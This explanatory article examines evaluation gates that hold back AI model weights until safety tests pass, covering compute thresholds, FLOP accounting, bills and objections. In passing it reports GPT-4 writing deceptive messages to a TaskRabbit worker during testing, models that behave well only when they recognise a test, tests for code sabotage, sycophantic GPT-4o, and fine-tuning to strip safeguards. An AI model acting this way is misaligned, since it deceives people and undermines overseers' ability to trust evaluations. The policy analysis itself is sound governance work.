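# Evaluation gates on large AI training runs: requiring passed safety tests before model weights are extracted or released

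## What an evaluation gate is

An evaluation gate is a rule that requires an artificial intelligence (AI) model to pass specified safety tests before its developer may, depending on the rule, train it, obtain a usable copy of it, or offer it to outsiders. Companies and governments have both tried gates of some kind. In the most far-reaching version, which is still a proposal, the chips that train a large model would keep it encrypted so that even its developer could not extract it until the tests were over.

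### How a large model is made

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed architecture that specifies how to combine them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. The weights start out random. At each training step, the software feeds the model a batch of text, compares its predictions with the real continuation, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions.

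Few developers publish the details of training, but *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents every stage for a family of models built at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has about 379 billion weights. In the first and longest phase, pre-training, it learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over 15.1 trillion tokens and 450,000 steps. A shorter phase, on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, taught it to handle long documents. The last phase, post-training, took 13.3 days. The team trained five specialists from the same starting weights by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and the software adjusts it towards those that score well. One learned to search the web, and another learned to use software tools. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes, and trained the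 merged model further on worked examples.

Hardware fails routinely in runs of this size, and training sometimes goes wrong. The software therefore saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model at that point, about every 250 steps, and a scheduled job copied finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage, outside the training cluster. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint 40 times during pre-training. Each checkpoint is a working model that anyone who holds it can run or train further. The K2 Team, for example, began the second half of pre-training from the weights alone and discarded the rest of the saved state. A gate therefore has to deal with a long series of working models, including the finished one.

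The finished weights take up 758 gigabytes, so they fit on an ordinary one-terabyte disk. According to RAND (2024), a US research organisation, someone who has a model's weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture to use it. RAND put the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. Reproducing the weights without a copy takes everything that went into the original run, and RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those prices are dated, but the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running one explains why the strictest gates concentrate on the weights. Someone with a private copy also escapes the developer's monitoring and restrictions.

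### Trigger, test, lock and gatekeeper

A gate has four parts. The trigger is the property of a training run or model that makes it subject to the gate. The test is the examination the model must pass. The lock is the encryption, legal ban or company rule that stops the developer from going ahead in the meantime. The gatekeeper is the person or body that decides whether the developer may go ahead.

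Suppose a law covers every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point), and a fictional company, Arden, plans a run three times as large. The size of the run is the trigger. The law requires one test, in which volunteers with some training in biology try to plan the production of a dangerous virus. Half use the model and half use a search engine, and the model fails if its group does better by more than a set margin. Until the result is in, Arden's weights stay encrypted on the chips, and Arden has no key. The gatekeeper is a group of five people outside the company who each hold a share of the key, and any three of them can release it.

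Arden's model fails. The company removes virology papers from its data, repeats much of the training and submits the new model, which passes. Three key-holders release the key, and Arden copies the weights to the servers it will use to sell access.

Without the lock, Arden could have started selling while the volunteers were still at work. Arden's own board could have been the gatekeeper, but the gate would have been weaker. Although the test is what detects the danger, a gate also needs a trigger, because somebody has to decide which of the world's many models to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends using computing power as the trigger, partly because many of the alternatives, such as a model's number of users, can be measured only after deployment.

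### Five places for a gate

A gate can come before or during training, before extraction (copying usable weights out of the training hardware), before internal deployment (use by the developer's own staff) or before release to outsiders. An early gate can prevent more, but there is less evidence to base the decision on.

Refusing to allow a training run can keep a dangerous model from existing at all, which also rules out its theft, its misuse and any accident with it inside the company. But before training there is no model to test. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers instead test weaker models, both their previous ones and small experimental ones made to prepare for the large run, and use the results to forecast what that run will produce. Some abilities emerge only at greater scale, as the paper acknowledged, and such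 a forecast can miss them.

During training, testers can examine checkpoints at intervals and halt the run if one fails. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could prove that automated tests had run on schedule and on the right model. A halt stops the model from becoming more capable but doesn't affect checkpoints that already exist, and in a run organised like K2-Horizon some of those would already be in outside storage. An early checkpoint can also pass because testers haven't yet discovered what it can do. Shevlane and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model (giving it a little extra training) during the tests to reveal hidden abilities.

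A gate before extraction lets training finish, so testers can examine the complete model. As long as the encryption holds, employees cannot sell the weights, intruders cannot use them and the developer cannot publish them. Encrypted backups may still leave the building. This gate cannot prevent harm that the model does from the training hardware. Testing also carries some risk. When evaluators at the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, examined GPT-4, they used it to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. Staff can also still use the model on the training hardware if the gate only blocks copying.

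A gate before internal deployment covers that use by staff. AI companies use their models as coding assistants for their own researchers, and Shevlane and colleagues suggested testing beforehand whether such a model can insert subtle vulnerabilities into code. This gate can protect the company's software, including the software that will train the next model. If the weights have already moved to ordinary company servers, the gate comes too late to protect them from theft.

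Release is the last point for a gate, and the form of release determines whether the developer can limit access afterward. A developer that offers a model as an online service can restrict or end access if it discovers a problem. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to widen access in stages and to test again after any update that could raise the risk. Developers cannot restrict access to weights they have already published. RAND observes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. For an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the gate before release is therefore the last one that can prevent harm, and it comes too late to prevent anything that has already happened inside the company.

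### Origins of the idea

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* had 21 authors, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It called for dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to. Its rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its makers did not intend.

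Shevlane and colleagues wrote that sufficiently worrying results should delay a planned training run or pause a current one. The developer would then look for the cause, change the data or the training method, or settle for a smaller model. They advised companies to avoid promising firm release dates to customers and investors, and to have other work ready for chips left idle by a pause. In a mature system, a risky run could need approval from an outside auditor or regulator. The paper describes the tests fully but only outlines who would enforce the results. It sets no numerical trigger, and enforcement depends on either the developer's own restraint or regulation that has not yet been written. Shevlane and colleagues also did not think tests were sufficient, since a model that recognises a test might behave well while it is being tested.

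The same year, the researcher David Dalrymple (known as davidad) published a stricter scheme with two thresholds based on the amount of computation used for a model. State or international inspectors would have to oversee any training run above the lower threshold, called Frontier. They would test for dangerous capabilities at various points, using a reserved, fixed share of the run's computing budget. They could pause the run at any time if they had evidence that the model was becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place, and the developer could appeal. The rules would forbid training above the higher threshold, called Horizon, unless a supermajority of an expert board judged the safety mechanisms adequate and every participating state agreed.

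Both thresholds would rise slightly every day so that capability would not jump suddenly when a pause ended. The board could lower them when researchers learned to get more out of the same computation. Below the Frontier threshold, testing could wait until after training, as long as the model's outputs had not yet reached people or vulnerable computer systems.

Dalrymple's inspectors had authority but no physical means of stopping anyone, and he left the problem of verification for later work. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), which Dalrymple co-wrote, offered part of the answer. It proposed adding a unit to AI chips, called flexHEG, that would enforce agreed rules on what the chips compute.

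In a short talk, *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) suggested that chips encrypt the weights of training runs above a certain threshold and permit extraction only after the evaluations "come up green". The chips could also run a second AI system that searches for new attacks on the model, and the weights could not be extracted until the model had withstood them. Runs that use reinforcement learning or biological sequence data, such as DNA, might also need tests. The rules would be public, and changing them would require a quorum, so that no authority could secretly shut down an owner's chips.

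Under the 2023 rules, a run between the thresholds continues unless an inspector stops it, whereas an encrypted model stays locked until test results allow it to be decrypted. Dalrymple presented the encryption scheme as one of several possible uses of the hardware and only outlined it, without specifying a threshold or a pass mark.

### Rules that resemble a gate

Under a reporting duty, a developer must tell the authorities about a run or a test result, but may then carry on. Liability makes the developer pay after harm has occurred. That may encourage caution beforehand, but it does not hold back a model whose risks the developer has misjudged. A flat ban on large runs does block them, but no test result can lift it. Dalrymple's Horizon threshold is close to such a ban, but a good enough safety case (a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use)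 could win an exemption.

A law that requires tests but lets the developer release the model regardless of the results is harder to classify. In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill of this kind, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

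The bill contains no required safety criteria, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described it as prohibiting deployment until a model meets them. The programme would send each developer a formal report on the risks found and draw up recommended containment measures. A developer that had cooperated could then release a model even if it did badly. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a comment from a research institute concerned with catastrophic AI risks, called the arrangement "disclosure before deployment", which fits the text better.

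Whether such a case counts as a gate depends on whether any test result would keep the model locked. Under this bill, none would. The bill has a trigger, tests and a lock, but taking part in the tests is enough to open the lock, and no official may refuse a release because of the results. An official might delay a release by repeatedly requesting more material, since the bill sets no time limit, but that power doesn't depend on the results. If the results were binding, the bill would create a gate, but only before release, because it defines deployment as access outside the developer's custody. MIRI regretted that the bill requires no disclosure before training or internal use.

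The Risk Evaluation Act was still a proposal in February 2026. It would also give the Secretary of Energy 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, including licensing requirements. A licence that depended on test results would provide the missing power to refuse.

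## The argument for gates and the objections to it

The case for evaluation gates rests on five premises:

1. Some AI models could cause severe harm if they were freely available.
2. Nobody can recall weights after a developer has published them or a thief has copied them.
3. Tests can reveal the danger beforehand.
4. A gate can hold a model back until the tests are over.
5. The harm avoided is greater than the cost of waiting.

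Premises 3 and 4 depend on how reliable the tests are and whether anyone can keep weights secure, and the evidence on both comes later. Premises 1, 2 and 5 can be judged first. Most objections to gates concern premise 5, which is about the downsides of waiting.

### Severe harm from freely available models

Freely available models have already done some harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. But advocates of gates are usually concerned with mass casualties from an engineered pandemic or an attack on a power grid, and the evidence for those risks is indirect. MIRI (2024), advising the US Commerce Department on open weights, thought that the systems of the time were probably too weak to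 cause a catastrophe and asked for rules designed with later systems in mind.

Open models have come close to closed ones in at least one worrying field. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model on hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological weapons. This comparison doesn't show that an attacker could complete the laboratory work with either model's help.

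Even some opponents of strict controls accept the first premise. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner argues against lasting restrictions on access, but she agrees that advanced AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier and that a single attack could kill thousands or millions of people. People disagree about how likely such an attack is and how much blame any particular model would bear. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing each model with the tools people already have, because a model that only duplicates cheap and accessible abilities adds little risk. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, wrote the framework together.

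### Why nobody can recall weights

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it can't disable the copies. It also can't make anyone install a correction, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out is true of open-weight models in general.

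Weights can also get out against the developer's wishes. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Meta's Llama appeared online a week after Meta began giving it to researchers on request. MIRI mentioned research on models that would run only on particular hardware, which would make a leaked copy useless. Without a safeguard like this, MIRI thought there was probably no way to regain control of leaked weights.

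Anyone with a copy of a model can also remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before release, but Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated leading methods for doing this.

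A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are published, which is a reason to wait when the evidence is poor. The argument is much weaker for online services.

Although the copies are permanent, the extra danger they create may be temporary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. If another developer is going to publish an equally capable model in eight months, blocking the first one delays the danger by eight months. The second premise is therefore true, but how much it matters in a given case depends on which other models are about to become available.

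### Does the danger lie in the model or in its use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying how people will use it. One of their examples is phishing, in which a fraudulent email persuades someone to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like an ordinary office reminder about a deadline. The malicious content is on the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Biology presents the same difficulty, because most of a bioterrorist's questions would be ordinary questions about synthetic biology. Narayanan and Kapoor would put defences where attacks arrive, as email scanners do, and use tests mainly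 for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at that of the system or its setting, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. When deciding whether to release a model, Tse and colleagues would consider where people will run it, who might misuse it, what a skilled attacker could get out of it, and how well society could withstand the result. Under their approach, the same model could be acceptable in a country that screens orders for synthetic DNA but unacceptable in one that doesn't.

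This answer works for some dangers. A gatekeeper has to judge how much a model would add to attackers' abilities, and can do so without sorting innocent emails from fraudulent ones. But if a model makes everybody slightly better at writing, there is no sensible threshold for blocking it. Gates make more sense for abilities that few legitimate users need and that are hard to defend against once attackers have them.

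### Competition and political power

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that licences and similar restrictions would mean fewer companies making models and more applications depending on each model. A flaw in one model would then expose all the products built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines that all ran Microsoft Windows. They also doubt that a state may legitimately restrict people's freedom because of beliefs about AI that reasonable people reject.

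The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes the political objection that a restriction on releases burdens the makers of a tool rather than the criminals who misuse it. The paper also predicts that such powers would grow, because a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to license models, then restrict open weights, and perhaps eventually control what researchers may publish. It cites the precedent of encryption software, on which the US government once imposed export controls, even opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

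One reply is to exempt small developers from the gate. Tse and colleagues reserve the most intensive testing for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and would ask only for simplified tests and self-governance for models well below that level. This spares a start-up with a modest model but not one trying to overtake the leading companies, and critics most want to protect competition from the latter. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), supporters of regulating models answer that rules for developers leave users free to deploy the technology as they see fit. A gate might therefore leave fewer companies making models but make it easier to build on the models they release.

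On political power, *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the procedures of an approval system would protect developers who felt wronged. An agency that must apply published criteria and give reasons has less room for favouritism than an official who can refuse a release at will. Under either arrangement, a later government could still widen the criteria.

### Open research

Some AI safety research requires access to a model's weights, because researchers studying how a model works internally need to inspect and alter its parameters, and an online service doesn't allow that. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the best of its time. Open weights also let organisations with confidential data run a model on their own premises, and let speakers of less common languages adapt it. MIRI, despite its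 worries about future models, counted outside research as an important reason to make current ones more open.

Supporters of gates usually answer that release need not be all or nothing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Z.AI took a similar approach with GLM-5.3. It first let approved security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then widened access and launched an online service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This example shows that a company can delay publication for testing and still publish, but it isn't independent evidence that the procedure worked, because Z.AI developed the model and co-wrote the framework that cites this example.

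Staged access preserves only part of the benefit. A developer chooses which researchers to approve, and those without connections may have to wait. The loss is greatest for a model that fails its safety tests, because outside safety researchers have the most reason to study dangerous models.

### Delay, defence and adaptation

Withholding a model also keeps it from people who would use it to prevent harm. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of removing knowledge of virology from a model, which might hinder both bioterrorists and scientists trying to fight disease. Kapoor and Narayanan note that tools that automatically find software flaws have been freely available for years, and that defenders benefited because they had better access to the systems they were testing. A long delay could therefore lead to deaths, though Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no reliable way to quantify the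 benefits lost to restrictions.

They would rather put the effort into resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, pay people to report software vulnerabilities, and help hospitals and power companies test their own systems. These measures work whether an attacker uses a gated model, a foreign one or none at all. Controls on models may also fail suddenly if someone finds a much cheaper way to train them. Training costs have already been falling. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and a company's claim two years later that it could match the performance for a tenth of the price.

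Toner takes a middle position. She thinks that trying to keep an ability from terrorists indefinitely would require ever more intrusive surveillance and would still fail, because abilities that are expensive at first soon become cheap. But she supports limited delay. She calls the time between a new ability's first appearance and its general availability an adaptation buffer, and governments can use it to stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring and repair vulnerable systems. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly concede that testing before deployment, done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

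On this view, a gate achieves little if nobody uses the delay to prepare, and an immediate release wouldn't leave enough time for preparation. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government's record on resilience has been underwhelming, which weakens the case for relying on resilience alone. Toner limits her argument to misuse. She is less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control, and Mark and Scher think resilience may be impossible against a system that exceeds human intelligence generally.

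### A worked calculation

Suppose the fictional company Arden has finished another model and a government is deciding whether to require a gate for it. All the figures here are invented. The model has a 0.5% chance of causing severe harm, with a loss of $100 billion, so the expected loss without a gate is $500 million. The tests catch 60% of dangerous models, so a gate would reduce the expected loss by $300 million.

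The delay costs $150 million. The tests also have a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a safe product worth $2 billion, which adds an expected $100 million. The gate's expected cost is $250 million, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how many dangerous models the tests catch.

| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | Tests catch 60% | Tests catch 40% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected loss avoided | 300 | 200 |
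| Cost of delay | 150 | 150 |
| Expected cost of wrongly blocking the product | 100 | 100 |
| Net result | +50 | −50 |

The gate breaks even when the tests catch half of all dangerous models. The result is even more sensitive to the chance of harm. If that chance were 0.05%, tests that catch 60% of dangerous models would save only $30 million; if it were 5%, they would save $3 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude, because there are no comparable past events and no precise model. People who agree on every other figure in the table could therefore still disagree about the gate.

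The calculation assumes that blocking Arden's model prevents the entire loss, although a rival might release a similar model or someone might steal the weights. It omits the expense of running the gate, any loss of competition, and the model's value to patients and defenders beyond what they would pay for it. It also omits deaths unless someone has assigned them a monetary value.

It also considers only one model, while Tse and colleagues warn that small risks can accumulate over successive releases. Twenty independent models, each with a 0.5% chance of disaster, would carry a combined chance of about 9.5%. The costs of twenty gates add up too, so the average balance between the cost of gates and the losses they prevent stays the same. But a society may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster it could not recover from.

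### Harm that nobody can compensate

Such a disaster is also the best test of the alternatives to a gate. A disclosure rule requires developers to warn people, but a warning prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. According to Reuters, Anthropic's draft prospectus for selling shares warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams argues that this warning may protect the company from its shareholders but does nothing for the public. Disclosure could do more if it told hospitals or software companies what to prepare for and they had time to prepare.

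Liability encourages caution only up to the amount a developer can pay. If Arden and its insurers could pay at most $2 billion, a 0.5% chance of disaster would have an expected cost of $10 million for them and $500 million for society as a whole. Compulsory insurance could narrow that difference, but it could not compensate people who died. Victims might also struggle to prove that a particular model caused their losses. Regulators often learn from disasters, but only if society survives them. Mark and Scher give the example of the United States creating its Federal Aviation Administration in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

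A gate takes effect before anyone is hurt, but by Arden's figures, tests that catch 60% of dangerous models would still leave a 0.2% chance of severe harm.

A flat limit on training compute does not depend on tests, so it could stop a dangerous model that would have passed them. It would also stop harmless models of the same size and permit dangerous ones below the limit. Toner's point about falling costs also applies, because an ability that takes a run above the limit today may take only a run below it a few years later.

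## Training compute as the trigger

Most gates proposed so far, like the flat limits on large runs, use training compute, the total FLOP spent on training a model, to decide which models they cover. Compute is an indirect measure of danger: more compute generally makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. It is also one of the few facts about a model that a regulator can learn before the model exists.

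### Why regulators count operations

Developers have to plan how much compute a run will use because they have to pay for it. Regulators can therefore get an estimate before training starts and check it afterwards, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues point out in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They can also compare runs on different kinds of chip, and once everyone agrees what to count, calculating the total takes little judgment. Because compute is expensive, a high enough threshold applies only to companies with a great deal of money, not to universities or individual researchers.

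Large runs are also hard to hide. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, while just a few can run the finished model. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, so inspectors have a manageable number of places to check. After training, copies of the model could be running almost anywhere.

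### Estimating the size of a run

For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Predicting the next token takes two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. For models that use only part of their network for each token, the formula counts only the weights in use.

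Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training one with 400 billion weights on the same data takes 3.6 × 10²⁵. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, including evaluations. Recent US bills set their threshold at 10²⁶. The smaller model is below both thresholds, while the larger one is above the European threshold and at about a third of the American one. Both examples resemble Meta models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3 70B took slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP and that Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵.

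Training compute is typically proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples, so a single compute threshold can replace separate limits on model size and the amount of data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this as a reason for using compute.

The guidelines also describe a method based on the hardware. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them at 40% of that speed for 104 days. Multiplying these figures gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as for the 400-billion-weight model. If an inspector had both estimates, and the one based on the model's declared size was only a third of the one based on the chips, the inspector would have good reason to ask about the rest of the computation.

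People without access to either the design or the hardware have to estimate a model's training compute. When a company publishes too little, Epoch AI infers a language model's compute from its benchmark scores. In checks against models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10²⁵, which would have wrongly put it above the European threshold. A gate based on compute therefore requires either that developers report honestly or that inspectors can check the chips.

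### What counts towards the total

Suppose Arden, the fictional company, spends 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pre-training and another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning (RL). If a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ counts only pre-training, Arden's model is 10% below it. If RL counts too, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the model crosses the threshold halfway through the RL phase.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would cover Arden's model. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification.

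Even a rule that counts RL must specify which part of it. Much of the compute in RL goes to generating the model's attempts at a task, and only some goes to updating the weights. If three quarters of Arden's RL compute went into generating attempts, counting only the updates would give a total of 9.5 × 10²⁵, too low for the rule to cover the model. The bill's phrase "computing for" these stages is broad enough to include both. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the European count covers computation that directly contributes to updating the weights, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data made by a model). Generating attempts during RL would presumably count as well.

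Synthetic data raises the further problem of how to treat the model that generated it. Suppose a 400-billion-weight model (the teacher) generates one trillion of the 15 trillion tokens on which Arden trains a 70-billion-weight model (the student). Generating text takes about two operations per weight per token, so this takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the teacher took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
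|---|---:|---|
| The student's training | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The student's training and the writing of the data | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
| All of this and the teacher's training | 4.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

In Europe, the training compute attributed to a student model depends on how it learned. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), if a model is made by distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) or quantization (storing the same weights less precisely to save space), the original model's compute is added to its own. But distillation is also a form of training on another model's outputs, so a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about which description fits. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not mention teacher models or synthetic data.

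Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommend counting everything a developer spends on a project, including teacher models, data preparation and abandoned versions. They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. V3 had learned partly from a stronger model, R1, whose cost DeepSeek left out. The two models are hard to separate because R1 was itself made by training V3 further, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats them as one.

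The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large technology companies, had recommended a narrower count that leaves out repeated computation and discarded branches. The forum's rule would ignore the work that the K2 Team threw away when it went back to earlier checkpoints, while Casper, Bailey and Schreier would include it. These three would exempt measures taken only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that companies would have no reason to skimp on them. They would also exempt open models and datasets that a developer gets free from someone else, because their history is often impossible to trace. A company could abuse this second exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then building on it, so regulators might still count anything the same developer had released in, for example, the previous six months.

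Dalrymple's 2023 rules have the broadest count, which would include every computation in a run's causal history back to September 2021. That covers any earlier model from which training started, any model that might have written some of the data, and whatever went into those models in turn. A run that started from random numbers and used only data proven to be older than September 2021 would not need its history traced. The rules would catch Arden's student, but they may be unworkable for ordinary training data. Text collected from the web in 2026 contains the output of many models, and nobody could identify them all.

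Dalrymple also adjusted for the format in which chips store numbers. Formats with fewer bits are less precise, so he suggested counting each operation as 0.7 of a standard FLOP in a 4-bit format, 1.0 in 8 bits, 1.2 in 16 bits, 1.3 in 32 bits and 1.33 in 64 bits. A run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations would count as 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 16 bits but 9 × 10²⁵ in 8 bits. He called the figures negotiable and wanted them to reflect how well models trained in each format predict text.

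A similar problem arises when a company modifies someone else's model. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that, under the European guidelines, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, had a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered, and the fine-tuning also had to cost more than $10 million.

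SB 1047 also required the original training to cost more than $100 million. The FRONTIER Act applies its main duties only to developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, with further duties for those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A company that had raised billions of dollars but had no revenue would therefore be exempt from these duties, however large its model. Casper, Bailey and Schreier would let either cost or compute trigger a requirement. This makes evasion harder, because a developer could otherwise replace computation with expensive human-written data, or the reverse.

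### How a fixed threshold ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a tenfold saving takes between about seven months and about two years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to a tenfold saving | FLOP needed after two years to match a model that takes 10²⁶ today |
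|---|---:|---:|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 times | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²² |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model in just over two years with a run barely above the European threshold and far below the American one. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that regulators must lower the threshold as efficiency improves, and must monitor smaller groups of chips because those become sufficient for a dangerous run. If a single consumer graphics card were eventually enough, control through compute would probably be impossible. The international agreement he analyses would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient, which is far more intrusive than testing models.

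Companies keep buying more and better chips, so the number of models above any fixed threshold grows. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* found two models above 10²³ FLOP in 2020, but more than 40 released in 2023. The European Commission now uses 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. According to The Stack, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that level, and another 126 that might be, by the time the Commission issued its guidelines in 2025.

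Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP ends in mid-2025 with 33 entries, plus 22 models that Epoch AI thought were probably below the threshold but couldn't rule out. Only two models have estimates above 10²⁶: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI considers its estimates precise for only nine of the 33.

In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its alternative scenarios for 2027 ranged from about 10 to about 80. These figures leave out obscure models and count a model and its later fine-tuned versions as one, so a law that covered each version separately would apply to more. Epoch AI had earlier projected that the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP would arrive in 2024, but the first, Grok-3, arrived in February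 2025.

A fixed threshold can therefore cover a growing number of models that are no longer unusual and miss efficient new ones that can do what only the largest models could do before.

### Rules for moving the threshold

Dalrymple's thresholds would rise a little every day, and the expert board could lower them by a fast but formal vote. This would let the board respond if a discovery suddenly made smaller runs dangerous. But a company that had planned and paid for a run below the threshold might find halfway through that the run was now above it.

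The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute threshold but not lower it. This would give smaller developers some certainty, since no official could extend the Act to them by lowering the threshold. The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold at least every two years, and a change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. But the ban on lowering the threshold conflicts with the bill's own criteria. The threshold is supposed to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary must consider improvements in efficiency when setting it, which are usually a reason to lower a threshold. If a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP turned out to be dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to bring similar models under the Act.

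According to Pistillo and colleagues, good reasons to raise a threshold can include better protective measures and evidence that models of a certain size are safe. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

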